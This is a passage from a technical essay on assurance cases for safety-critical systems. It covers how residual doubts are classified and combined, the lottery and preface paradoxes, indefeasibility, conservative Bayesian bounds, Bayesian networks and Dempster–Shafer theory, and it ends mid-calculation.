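When assessors judge whether a case is sound, they ignore its residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge how strange this sounds, because assessors gain confidence that there are no faults by ignoring doubts that might reveal some. They therefore require developers to justify ignoring each one. The developers must consider how likely they are to be wrong in setting the doubt aside and what the worst consequences would be, and show that the resulting risk is below a threshold of concern. Bloomfield and Rushby use four classes:

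- *Significant*: a single doubt poses a risk above the threshold. Developers may not treat it as residual and have to eliminate or reduce it.
- *Minor*: a single doubt is below the threshold, but many like it might together exceed it.
- *Manageable*: a group of minor doubts is small enough, in number and combined severity, to stay below the threshold.
- *Negligible*: even a large number of similar doubts would stay below the threshold.

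Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate these classes with a static analysis tool that cannot settle some questions about the code, so people must review them. Ten such questions might be acceptable, but not a hundred. In an invented example, the threshold is a 1 in 500 chance of a serious fault, and each human review has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing one. Ten reviews carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is manageable. A hundred carry a risk of about 1 in 100, so the developers would need a better tool or a second method of analysis. Warnings about coding style might be negligible however many there are.

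The result depends on how developers group the doubts. If they divided the hundred reviews into ten groups of ten, each group would look manageable, so somebody also has to consider the groups together.

Estimating the risks is also difficult. Engineers can often work out what would happen if a third sensor failed, but it is hard to know the consequences of a bug that nobody has found. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest collecting statistics on how reliably people review static analysis results. In general, they rely for now on the best efforts of experts.

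They also derive a limit on the probability that the top claim C is false:

P(not C) ≤ P(gaps in the reasoning) + P(misleading evidence) + P(misapplied steps)

The limit holds because C is true if no step has a gap, the evidence is not misleading and every step applies to the actual system. C can therefore be false only if at least one of the failures on the right occurs. However, the developers can estimate the terms on the right only from the doubts they have identified, so the limit leaves out any they have overlooked.

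### Eliminative argumentation

Some practitioners build the whole case out of defeaters. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed to establish scientific theories by refuting the reasons why they might be false. Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein developed this into an assurance method called eliminative argumentation. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), people using this method repeatedly challenge the claims, evidence and rules of inference, and become more confident in the argument as they eliminate the defeaters.

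To argue this way in Assurance 2.0, developers start from the claim that the system is *unsafe*, list the ways it could be, and try to refute each one. For example, static analysis might refute the claim that the software can crash with a runtime error. If every item on the list is false and the list is complete, the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a successful use of the method on the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. They prefer to argue directly that a system is safe, but they admit that the two approaches differ less than they appear to. Developers who argue that they have dealt with every hazard are in effect saying that they know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

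L. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who distinguished acceptance from belief, set out a theory of probability in which confidence grows as doubts disappear. He presented it in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) and named it after Bacon. The Baconian probability of a claim depends on how many relevant kinds of test the claim has survived. A value of zero means that the claim has no support, not that it is false, so a claim and its denial can both have a value of zero. Two claims together are as well supported as the weaker of them, so combining claims does not lower confidence as it usually does with ordinary probabilities. The theory therefore appeals to people who want to accept several claims and then accept what follows from them.

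Goodenough and his colleagues write Baconian confidence as the number of eliminated defeaters next to the total, such as 3|5. This does not mean 60% confidence, since the two remaining defeaters may be far more likely than the three that were eliminated. The notation can also make a less thorough search look better. A team that thinks of three defeaters and eliminates them all reaches 3|3, while a team that thinks of twenty and eliminates eighteen reaches only 18|20, though its case may be much better. Nor can a regulator use a count of defeaters to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking, because that requires multiplying the losses from error by ordinary probabilities.

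### Can anyone know that no credible defeater remains?

People can eliminate only the defeaters they have thought of. One common source of error is the assumptions people make without noticing, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "unknown knowns", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek.

Rushby considers a version of this problem from the philosophy of science. A metal bar expands in proportion to its rise in temperature, unless something rigid encases part of it, or somebody is hammering one end flat, or any of countless other exceptions applies. Carl Hempel thought that such open-ended conditions were a real difficulty for scientific theories. Rushby would treat them like a list of hazards. He says developers should state the conditions they rely on, give evidence that the list is sufficient, and tell reviewers that "this is where we make our stand". He concedes that developers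 cannot be sure they have found every condition.

He also answers the worry that reviewers could raise objections forever. As a case nears completion, its developers will have already answered most objections and can dismiss them quickly by pointing to the record. This is a good reply to repeated objections, but it does not rule out new ones.

Failing to think of defeaters is reassuring only to the extent that the search for them was thorough. Two teams can check this by searching separately and comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from how many marked fish they catch again. Suppose each team finds 20 defeaters and 16 are on both lists. The second team found 80% of the first team's defeaters, so it probably found about 80% of all defeaters, which suggests a total of 25. The teams have found 24 between them, so about one is missing. If only five were on both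 lists, the estimate would be 80, with 45 still missing. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all defeaters are equally easy to find. Since both teams will tend to miss the obscure ones, the true number is probably higher.

Software can widen the search for defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* investigate whether language models can suggest defeaters that people might miss. Even a long list of suggestions cannot establish that every defeater has been found.

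Nobody can know that a case is indefeasible, but assessors can establish that competent people searched in specified ways and found nothing that would change the decision. Evidence can support this more modest claim, which also gives developers a reason to stop searching.

### Indefeasibility and thresholds below certainty

An assessor who accepts with 96.7% confidence that the test oracle is right still gives a 3.3% chance that it is wrong. She would change her mind if someone discovered that it was wrong, so it is hard to see how her justification could be indefeasible.

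Rushby answers by distinguishing two ways evidence can fall short. Tests only sample what software can do, so another test could always reveal a fault. He calls this "graduated" defeat, and developers manage it by deciding how much to test and weighing the results. In "noetic" defeat, something wrong or missing undermines the whole basis of the evidence, as when engineers test the wrong version of the software. Indefeasibility requires developers to eliminate noetic defeaters but only to manage graduated ones.

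This does not settle the matter, because Rushby himself gives a faulty oracle as an example of noetic defeat. Evidence against a noetic defeater is as uncertain as other evidence, so in practice "eliminating" the defeater also means that the evidence against it passes a threshold.

A more convincing view is that the two requirements guard against different mistakes. Rushby writes that a case can be flawed because its evidence is too weak or because its developers overlooked something. Thresholds deal with weak evidence, and indefeasibility deals with oversights. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly explain that developers need not eliminate every doubt, but must identify them all and be confident that they will not change the decision. On this reading, the assessor has already allowed for a faulty oracle, and it remains to ask whether she has overlooked anything else. That resolves the conflict,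 but the slogan about new information should then not be taken literally, because the decision might well have to change if someone proved that the oracle was wrong.

### The dogmatism paradox

Taking the slogan literally could also be dangerous. Saul Kripke raised a puzzle about knowledge that Gilbert Harman published in *Thought* (1973). If someone knows a claim is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, because it is evidence against a truth. People should disregard evidence they know to be misleading. It seems to follow that once people know something, they may disregard all future evidence against it.

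Assessors who have accepted that the oracle is right could easily dismiss later evidence against it. Suppose an operator reports a wrong result of a kind that the oracle had passed. The assessors infer that the operator must be mistaken and file the report under "operator error", then do the same with the next one. Believing that the case is indefeasible makes this worse, because if they think no credible information could change the decision, they will conclude that any report that would change it is not credible.

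Harman replies that new evidence can destroy knowledge. The person may have known the claim before the new evidence arrived, but does not know it afterwards, so they can no longer conclude that the evidence is misleading. The reply is even simpler for acceptance, because assessors who accept a claim never assumed that they knew it. Suppose that the operator's report is 50 times as likely if the oracle is wrong as if it is right. The odds that the oracle is right then fall from about 29 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1, which lowers the assessor's confidence from 96.7% to 37%. If she had replaced her 96.7% with 100% when she accepted the claim, Bayes' theorem would have kept her at 100% whatever the operator reported.

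Accepting a claim therefore requires conditions for reconsidering it, best written down before anyone has a reason to explain contrary evidence away. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that evaluators state in their sentencing statement what evidence could disprove the case. Gohar and colleagues want the record of an unresolved defeater to include arrangements for monitoring it and the events that should trigger a new evaluation. Developers also need to decide what happens to the system while they investigate. During development, they can mark the claim as unsupported, but once people depend on the system, they cannot always switch it off.

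How strong the evidence must be to reopen a claim depends on how far the original confidence exceeded the threshold. With a threshold of 95%, an assessor who was 96.7% confident should reconsider once she sees evidence that is about 1.5 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. An assessor who was 99.99% confident would need evidence more than 500 times as likely. Developers should therefore record the original confidence beside the claim.

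Conditions written in advance cover only the problems somebody foresaw. Gohar and colleagues criticize existing continuous monitoring systems because they rely on predefined triggers and can miss changes in the context. Barrett and colleagues want a process that can handle threats discovered after deployment and investigate the most significant ones first. Rushby expects the problem to be worse for self-driving cars, which meet other road users who behave unexpectedly, and for medical devices that hospital staff connect to each other at a patient's bedside. He proposes doing part of the assurance work when such systems are assembled or running. Somebody also needs the authority to reopen a case for a reason nobody listed in advance.

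## How doubt adds up or cancels when claims are combined

Assessors weigh the evidence for each claim separately, but an assurance case depends on all of its premises being true. Doubts small enough to ignore individually may add up to a doubt too large to ignore. Doubt about a claim may also shrink when several lines of evidence support it.

### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961). Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Ticket 1 has a 99.9% chance of losing, so anyone with a threshold of 99% may accept that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. If people may also accept whatever follows from the claims they have accepted, they may accept that all 1,000 tickets will lose, although they know that one will win. Raising the threshold does not help, because for any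 threshold short of 100%, the same problem arises in a big enough lottery.

David Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) is about an author who has checked every statement in her book and accepts each one. In the preface she admits that the book must still contain mistakes, as her earlier books did. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet the statements and the preface cannot all be true.

Developers of a large assurance case are in a similar position to the author. They may have good evidence for every premise and still expect, from experience with other cases, that at least one is false.

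Small doubts about individual premises can add up to a large doubt about whether all of them are true. Suppose, for illustration, that a case has one premise for each of the 71 objectives in DO-178C and that assessors are 99% confident in each premise. If the premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^71, or about 49%. Each premise would pass a 95% threshold, but the chance that at least one is false would be about 51%.

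When each of 71 premises has a 1% chance of being false and nobody knows how they depend on each other, the probability that all of them are true could be anywhere from 29% to 99%. It is 29% if no two premises are ever false together, because the doubts then add up to 71%. It is 99% if all the doubts have a single cause, such as a faulty tool that produced all the evidence.

The top claim may be true even if a premise is false. For example, the software might be correct even though the test oracle was wrong. The probability that all the premises of a valid argument are true is therefore only a lower bound on the probability that its conclusion is true.

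### Restricting conjunction, or asking for stability

Kyburg himself responded by restricting conjunction. People may accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, but they may not combine these claims into "every ticket will lose". This avoids the contradiction, but it would be useless in an assurance case, where a reasoning step needs all its premises at once.

A milder restriction lets people combine accepted claims as long as the total doubt stays small. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed that doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument is never greater than the sum of the doubts about its premises. Assessors who allow 5% doubt for the whole argument could therefore use five premises at 99% confidence each. With 71 premises, the average confidence would have to be about 99.93%.

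Hannes Leitgeb's reply, in *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014), keeps the rule that a person who believes two claims should also believe their conjunction, but requires more than high probability for belief. In his theory, a claim is stable if its probability would stay above one half whatever the person learned, as long as the new information was consistent with the claim and had some chance of being true. All of a person's beliefs must follow from a single stable claim. The person can then combine beliefs freely, because the conjunction of all of them is more probable than not.

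The lottery beliefs fail this test. Someone who thinks ticket 1 will lose might learn that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. This is consistent with ticket 1 losing, but the probability that it loses drops to 50%, so the claim was not stable. In the example with 71 independent premises, nobody could believe them all at 99% each, because their combined probability is only 49%. At 99.1% each, the combination reaches 53% and just passes. A limit of one half is a low standard for an airliner, but Leitgeb's theory also works with a higher one.

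The main difficulty with the theory is that stability depends on which possibilities a person distinguishes. If the person considers only whether ticket 1 will win, the claim that it will lose is stable, because nothing the person could learn would lower its probability without refuting it. The claim becomes unstable once the person considers the other tickets separately. Similarly, the operator's report in the previous section lowered the assessor's confidence that the test oracle was right from 96.7% to 37% without refuting that claim, since operators make mistakes. The claim is therefore unstable for an assessor who considers such reports possible.

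Stability and indefeasibility both concern how new information would affect a conclusion. Leitgeb's stability test covers all information consistent with the claim, however improbable, but only if the person has the relevant possibilities in mind. Indefeasibility covers only credible information, but it requires developers to search for possibilities they have not thought of, so it protects better against oversights such as the stopped clock.

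Indefeasibility helps less with the lottery paradox. Leitgeb defines stable beliefs so that they are probable in combination, but assessors who check 71 premises one at a time might find that no credible information would overturn any of them, even though the chance that all are true is only 49%. They would need to calculate the combined probability to notice this.

### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

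Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two ways to do the calculation. The product rule comes from the definition of conditional probability. For two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If claims A and B are independent, P(B | A) equals P(B), so assessors can multiply their confidence in A by their confidence in B to get their confidence that both are true.

Bloomfield and Rushby argued that assessors could multiply their confidence in claims A and B even if the claims were not independent. Assessors judge B while assuming the rest of the case, so their confidence in B is P(B | A). But this works only if they judged A without assuming B. Suppose A and B are each 90% probable and are always true or false together. An assessor who judges each claim while assuming the other will be 100% confident in both, and multiplying gives 100%, although the probability that both are true is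 90%.

The sum-of-doubts rule starts from the probability that at least one claim is false:

P(not A or not B) = P(not A) + P(not B) − P(not A and not B)

The last term cannot be negative, so the doubt about the combination is at most the sum of the separate doubts, whether or not the claims are independent. This explains the figure of 29% for the 71 premises.

The product rule and the sum-of-doubts rule nearly agree when doubts are small. For six premises at 99% each, both give about 94%. At 90% each, the product rule gives 53% and the sum-of-doubts rule gives 40%.

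Both rules give low confidence in large arguments. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, every claim rests on three subclaims and a sideclaim, and each premise at the bottom has a confidence of 99%. By the product rule, confidence is 96% one level up, 85% at the second level and 53% at the third. At the fourth level, where the argument has 256 premises, confidence is less than 8% by the product rule and zero by the sum-of-doubts rule.

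Bloomfield and Rushby wondered how this fits with the safety record of modern aircraft. They suggest that such calculations underestimate safety by ignoring how the systems work. A flight-control computer reads its sensors many times a second, so if a rare fault makes one output wrong, the next few usually correct the effect. Backup systems hide other faults. A claim that the software has no faults may therefore be false without passengers being harmed.

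Bloomfield and Rushby themselves point out that, under these rules, deleting a whole branch of the argument always increases the calculated confidence in the top claim, because the doubts in that branch disappear. Developers could make their case look stronger by deleting the evidence about the test oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the step above the missing branch would no longer be deductive, so the developers would have to change the argument to repair it. The reply is fair, but it means the calculated confidence is meaningless until someone has checked the logic.

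In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use because the calculated confidence in the top claim is always very low and hardly depends on the argument's content. They now think the underlying mistake was to apply a single calculation to every kind of reasoning step. In logic, all the subclaims have to be true. But developers may list several subclaims because each covers a different situation, or because each supports the same conclusion in a different way, and these two cases should affect confidence differently. Bloomfield and Rushby still use the old rules as warning signs, since a single weak subclaim strongly affects the result of each.

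### Rules for different kinds of support

The new rules represent doubt about a parent claim as a set of scenarios in which it is false. Each subclaim eliminates some of them, and the right calculation depends on how the eliminated scenarios overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules on a step with three subclaims at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Rule | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
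|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partition, equal weights | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Partition, weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
| Containment | the largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Diversity | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

Doubt about the parent claim ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150, depending on the rule used to combine the claims. Choosing the wrong rule can therefore cause a bigger error than misjudging the evidence.

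Combining diverse evidence for a claim can reduce doubt about it. Suppose developers use both tests and static analysis to show that their software contains no unreachable code. The tests alone give them 95% confidence in this claim, and the static analysis alone gives them 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the probability that both are wrong is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so their combined confidence in the claim is 99.5%.

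Confidence goes up because the software has no unreachable code if *either* method has reached the right conclusion for the right reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby still require both subclaims to be true before anyone may deduce the parent claim, and the probability that both are true is only 85.5%. But that figure comes from the product rule, which estimates the probability that all the premises are true, whereas the diversity rule estimates the probability that the conclusion is true.

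The step also needs a sideclaim that the two methods are sufficiently diverse and independent. For assessors who are 90% confident in it, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful.

The result, 89.5%, is even lower than the 95% from the tests alone. Multiplying by the confidence in the sideclaim assumes that the software is certain to contain unreachable code if the two methods are not independent. It is more reasonable to assume that static analysis would then add nothing, leaving the 95% from the tests. On that assumption, confidence would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%, so 89.5% is a safe lower limit but a poor estimate.

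Containment is the extreme case of dependence, in which one method eliminates every scenario that the others do. Confidence is then no higher than the best method provides. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this rule except as a cautious answer when developers cannot show that their methods are independent. With two subclaims at 49%, for example, the diversity rule gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if the methods overlap completely, to 98%, if they do not overlap at all.

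The **partition rule** applies to subclaims that cover separate situations. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a system with two hazards and divide the risk into three parts: 60% comes from the first hazard alone, 30% from the second alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the average weighted by share of risk is 90.5%. Multiplying this by 99% confidence in the sideclaim that the three parts do not overlap and leave nothing out gives 89.6%.

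If each hazard's weight is the share of dangerous situations that involve that hazard alone (60% for the first), then the average of 90.5% is a sensible estimate of the chance that the system will cope with the *next* dangerous situation. But developers usually want to claim that the system handles *every* hazard, and that claim cannot be more probable than the least probable subclaim, which is 80%. An average can also be high when one subclaim is very weak and many others are strong, as Graydon and Holloway showed in their counterexamples to methods of this kind.

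**Cumulative support.** Sometimes each subclaim matters only if the previous ones are true. Suppose, using the numbers in the table, that assessors of a hospital pump are 90% confident that its sensor detects every blockage. Given that it does, they are 89% confident that the alarm always sounds in time. Given both, they are 95% confident that a nurse will respond. Multiplying the three gives 76.1% confidence that all three subclaims are true.

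This is the product rule with conditional probabilities, so it is exact even when the claims aren't independent. Bloomfield and Rushby also use it to recalculate a cyber misuse example from Barrett and colleagues. In the table, the conditional probabilities (0.89 and 0.95) are higher than the unconditional ones (0.85 and 0.8), as they might be if the same careful team built every part of the pump. When the dependencies are too complicated for any of these rules, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network.

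### When a second line of evidence lowers confidence

Engineers often use two different systems for the same safety function, so that one can work if the other fails. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, ask whether the same idea works for arguments. They model a claim about a system's probability of failure that is supported by two "legs", one based on testing and the other on formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby adapted their testing network from this model.

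In Littlewood and Wright's model, adding a second leg that supports the claim can sometimes reduce confidence in it, although one would expect two legs to give more confidence than either alone.

An invented example shows how it can happen. Imagine 1,000 pieces of software. In 800 the specification is complete and the software is correct, and in 150 the specification is complete but the software is faulty. The other 50 have a specification that omits the difficult cases, and they will fail in use. A proof is often hard to finish for a complete specification, but easy if the specification has left out everything difficult. The two methods succeed at these rates:

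| | Number | Passes its tests | Proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct software | 800 | 100% | 50% |
| Faulty software, complete specification | 150 | 10% | 5% |
| Incomplete specification | 50 | 90% | 90% |

Of the 860 pieces of software that pass their tests, 800 are correct, so passing raises confidence from 80% to 93.0%. A successful proof alone raises it to 88.4%. But if the outcomes are independent within each row, about 441 pieces of software both pass their tests and have a successful proof, and 400 of those are correct. Confidence after both results is therefore 90.7%, lower than the 93.0% after passing the tests alone.

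This is because the tests have already caught most of the faulty software, so an incomplete specification is the main remaining source of doubt. A proof does not reduce that doubt, since it succeeds even more often when the specification is incomplete than when the software is correct. The diversity rule would have multiplied doubts of 7.0% and 11.6%, giving 99.2% confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a formula for how much a second piece of evidence adds. In their 2024 paper on confidence, they use the chain rule to write the probability of C, E₁ and E₂ together in two ways. Setting these equal gives

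P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which new evidence E₂ multiplies the probability of the claim C when assessors already have E₁. It is largest when E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely if C is also true. In the invented example, the chance of a successful proof is 50% for correct software that has passed its tests and 51.3% for all software that has passed its tests. The factor is therefore slightly less than 1, so a successful proof slightly lowers confidence in the claim.

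The formula also helps developers choose evidence. After the software passes one set of tests, they can ask which further results would still be unlikely if it were wrong. A review of the specification by people who know how the system will be used might help far more than a proof, because the reviewers would look for faults in the specification that the tests and the proof both miss.

Even with independent methods, the diversity rule can count the same confidence twice. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that the software has no unreachable code, and static analysis leaves her confidence unchanged. Testing then raises it to 95%, which should be her final confidence. But the diversity rule multiplies doubts of 10% and 5% and gives her 99.5%. The rule would be almost right if she had started at 50% and the two methods, each used alone, would have raised her confidence to 90% and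 95%. Bayes' theorem would then give about 99.4%.

A simple correction is to use the share of doubt that each method removes, a measure proposed by Crupi and colleagues. In this example she starts with 10% doubt, static analysis removes none of it and testing removes half, which leaves 5%. Bloomfield and Rushby describe evidence as eliminating concerns, and this measure fits that description better than posterior probabilities do.

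### What rounding up hides

The diversity rule can make the doubt about a claim very small, but even a small doubt may account for most of the danger. To estimate the total risk, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a "chain of confidence" formula, for which they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is the probability that the assurance argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct, and R₂ is the risk if it is not.

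Suppose P is 99%, R₁ is a one in a million chance of an accident, and R₂ is one in a hundred. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

or about one in 10,000. The 1% doubt supplies 99% of this risk. Someone who rounded 99% up to certainty would report a risk of one in a million, which is about a hundred times too low.

Developers can also use the formula to see which improvements are worth making. Making R₁ ten times smaller hardly changes the total, but increasing P from 99% to 99.9% reduces it to about a ninth. Developers can also reduce R₂, for instance by adding a simple backup system whose safety does not depend on the main argument.

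Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply the same reasoning to a new type of aircraft. Assessors are 99% confident that the chance of a catastrophic accident is at most one in a billion per flight, and they are sure that it is no worse than one in a thousand. The risk on the next flight is then at most about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure originally claimed. The paper recommends fallback claims to lower this limit. If the developers could show, with 90% confidence, that the chance would be at most one in 100,000 even if their main claim was wrong, the limit would drop to about one in 900,000.

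The assessors' figure of 99% may be too high. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting such claims are often wrong. Regulators could improve on guesswork by collecting records of how often accepted claims later proved false, and how badly.

An evaluator can still accept a claim for the purposes of deduction, but it is a mistake to calculate the risk as though accepting the claim had removed the doubt. She can deduce from accepted premises that a system is safe and still use 99% for P when she reports the risk.

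### Conservative bounds

British regulators faced the problem in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its designers originally required the software-based protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. After a review of the whole plant's safety case, the regulators found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could rely more on a simpler backup system.

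Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, recall that some people at the time seemed to be reasonably confident in a failure probability of one in 10,000, claim only one in 1,000, and think this cautious enough to treat as the true figure. The paper examines whether such reasoning is ever justified.

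Suppose an expert has a doubt of *x* that the system's failure probability is below *y*, and will say nothing more. The worst case consistent with this is that the failure probability is exactly *y* if she is right and 1 if she is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

This is the total-risk formula with R₂ set to 1. Using this limit in place of the unknown probability of failure on the next demand will not be too optimistic, as long as the expert's confidence was justified.

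The limit can never be lower than the expert's doubt, *x*. An expert who is 99% confident cannot justify a figure lower than one in 100, even if her claim was one in a billion. To justify one in 1,000 this way, the Sizewell experts would have needed 99.91% confidence in a claim of one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues consider this too demanding to be useful by itself.

The upper limit on the failure probability falls quickly once the system has worked for a while. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. Before any demands, the limit is about 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, it is 0.00057, because a system that usually fails would already have done so. The worst case is now a bad system that could plausibly have survived 50 demands. These results hold only if the demands are typical of real use and the testers would have noticed any failure.

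The limit never falls below the expert's original 0.0005, however long the system runs, because the worst case puts her entire 99% exactly at that value. The limit can go lower if she also thinks the system may have no faults. If 90 of her 99 percentage points are on the system being perfect, 1,000 demands without a failure bring the limit down to 0.000032. Bishop and colleagues think experts may be more comfortable with this kind of judgment. A simple design and a formal proof are reasons to think the developers got everything right, whereas it is hard to say what would show that a complicated program has faults but rarely fails.

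Confidence in a perfect system also explains how authorities can certify an airliner for many millions of flights. Let *p* be the confidence that it has no critical faults and *q* the chance per flight that a faulty one fails. The probability of *n* flights without a failure is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *p* at 90%, this never falls below 90%, however large *n* becomes. The 71 doubts in the earlier example added up because they concerned different premises. Here the same doubt, whether the design has a critical fault, applies to every flight, so it does not grow with the number of flights.

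Conservative Bayesian inference, as such worst-case methods are called, can then use flying experience to reduce the remaining risk. Flight tests may provide only about 1,000 flights, far too few to predict the whole life of a fleet. But as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, authorities initially need confidence in only a small number of aircraft for the first six months. If those months pass without a critical failure, they provide evidence for a larger fleet over the next six.

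A doubt that several parts of a system share is more dangerous when the parts are supposed to back each other up. Suppose two protection systems use similar software. Assessors are 99% confident that each system fails once in 10,000 demands, but if they are wrong about the software, each fails once in ten. The average failure probability of each system is about 0.0011, which is the right figure for one system on its next demand. Treating that average as the true value for both systems and multiplying gives a joint failure about once in 830,000 demands. Even if the failures are otherwise independent, the real figure is about once in 10,000, because whenever the assessors are wrong about one system, they are also wrong about the other.

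## Methods that carry uncertainty through the whole argument

Once an assessor accepts a claim, her remaining doubt about it no longer affects the deduction. Other methods keep that doubt in the calculation by putting numbers on the evidence and carrying them through each step of the argument to the top claim, so their users never have to treat a doubtful premise as true. This is close to what Jeffrey recommended. Researchers have proposed such methods for assurance cases since the 1990s, and most use either Bayesian networks or Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence.

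### Bayesian networks for a whole argument

The testing model in earlier sections is a small Bayesian belief network. Each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether the test oracle is right. An arc from the specification to the oracle means that the probability of a right oracle depends on whether the specification is right, and somebody has to supply a table with the probability for each case. Once the tables are complete, software can calculate how an observation at one node changes the probabilities at all the others, including from an effect back to its possible causes. With the inputs as printed, a failed test raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 1% to about 15%, even though nobody has rechecked the specification.

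In 2011, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed building such a network from an existing safety argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes how it works. Each node at the bottom represents a source of uncertainty, and an analyst uses data or judgment to rate the node's confidence from "very low" to "very high". Each node above is a weighted average of the nodes that feed into it. In one example, confidence that a computation is correct is the weighted average of confidence in its specification and in the proof that the software meets that specification.

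Averaging confidence in the proof with confidence in the specification is a strange choice. If the proof is perfect and the specification is certainly wrong, equal weights would give 50% confidence, but proving that software meets a wrong specification provides hardly any reason to trust the result.

A different objection, from Bloomfield and Rushby, is that the network of Denney and colleagues has the same shape as the argument, with an arc from each claim to the claim it supports. In the testing argument, the specification, the oracle and the test results appear on separate branches, and the diagram doesn't show that engineers derived the oracle from the specification. A program that converts the diagram into a network will therefore leave out the arc between the specification and the oracle. A person who knows how the engineers work has to add it, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "a creative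 act". Without such arcs, they argue, developers take on the complexity of a Bayesian network and lose its main advantage.

Building the network by hand takes a lot of work. A node that depends on five yes-or-no questions needs a table with 32 rows, and few experts could fill in 32 probabilities with much confidence. Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng proposed a standard pattern in 2012 to make this easier, but it still requires twelve nodes, nine probabilities and a table for every reasoning step. Graydon and Holloway doubt that this is practical for an argument with thousands of steps.

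### Dempster–Shafer theory

An assessor might give a claim a probability of 50% because she has strong evidence on both sides or because she has no evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory represents the two situations differently.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain the theory with a noisy sensor that looks at a signal light, which may be red, yellow or green. The sensor's reading may favor one color, or may only rule one out. Users of the theory therefore distribute a total "mass" of 1 over sets of colors as well as single colors. Here is an example with invented numbers:

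| Judgment | Mass |
|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 |
| Yellow | 0.20 |
| Green | 0.10 |
| Red or yellow, but unclear which | 0.15 |
| Could be any of the three | 0.05 |

The *belief* in a judgment is the total mass of everything that would make it true. The belief in red is 0.50, and the belief in "red or yellow" is 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.15, or 0.85. The *plausibility* of a judgment is 1 minus the belief in its denial. The belief in "yellow or green", the denial of red, is 0.30, so the plausibility of red is 0.70. The gap between 0.50 and 0.70 is the mass that is compatible with red but does not specifically support it, and a better sensor would narrow this gap.

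Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying their masses and assigning each product to whatever the two judgments have in common. Where they have nothing in common, as with "red" and "green", the rule discards the product and scales up the others so that they sum to 1.

Discarding conflict can have odd results. In a well-known example by Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and allows a 1% chance of a brain tumor. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also allows a 1% chance of a tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain. Critics have proposed many replacements for the rule, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

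Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee applied the theory to safety arguments in 2013. An analyst rates how sufficient and how insufficient each item of evidence is, and the remainder is uncertainty. They hoped that asking for both ratings would reduce confirmation bias. Their method then combines the ratings differently depending on the type of step in the argument.

If two items independently support the same claim, the method uses Dempster's rule. In an example from their paper, the claim is that a hazard will occur with a probability of less than one in a million. A fault tree analysis, which works out the combinations of failures that could cause the hazard, is 0.7 sufficient, 0.1 insufficient and 0.2 uncertain. Test results are 0.5 sufficient, 0.2 insufficient and 0.3 uncertain. The products are

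- sufficient: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66
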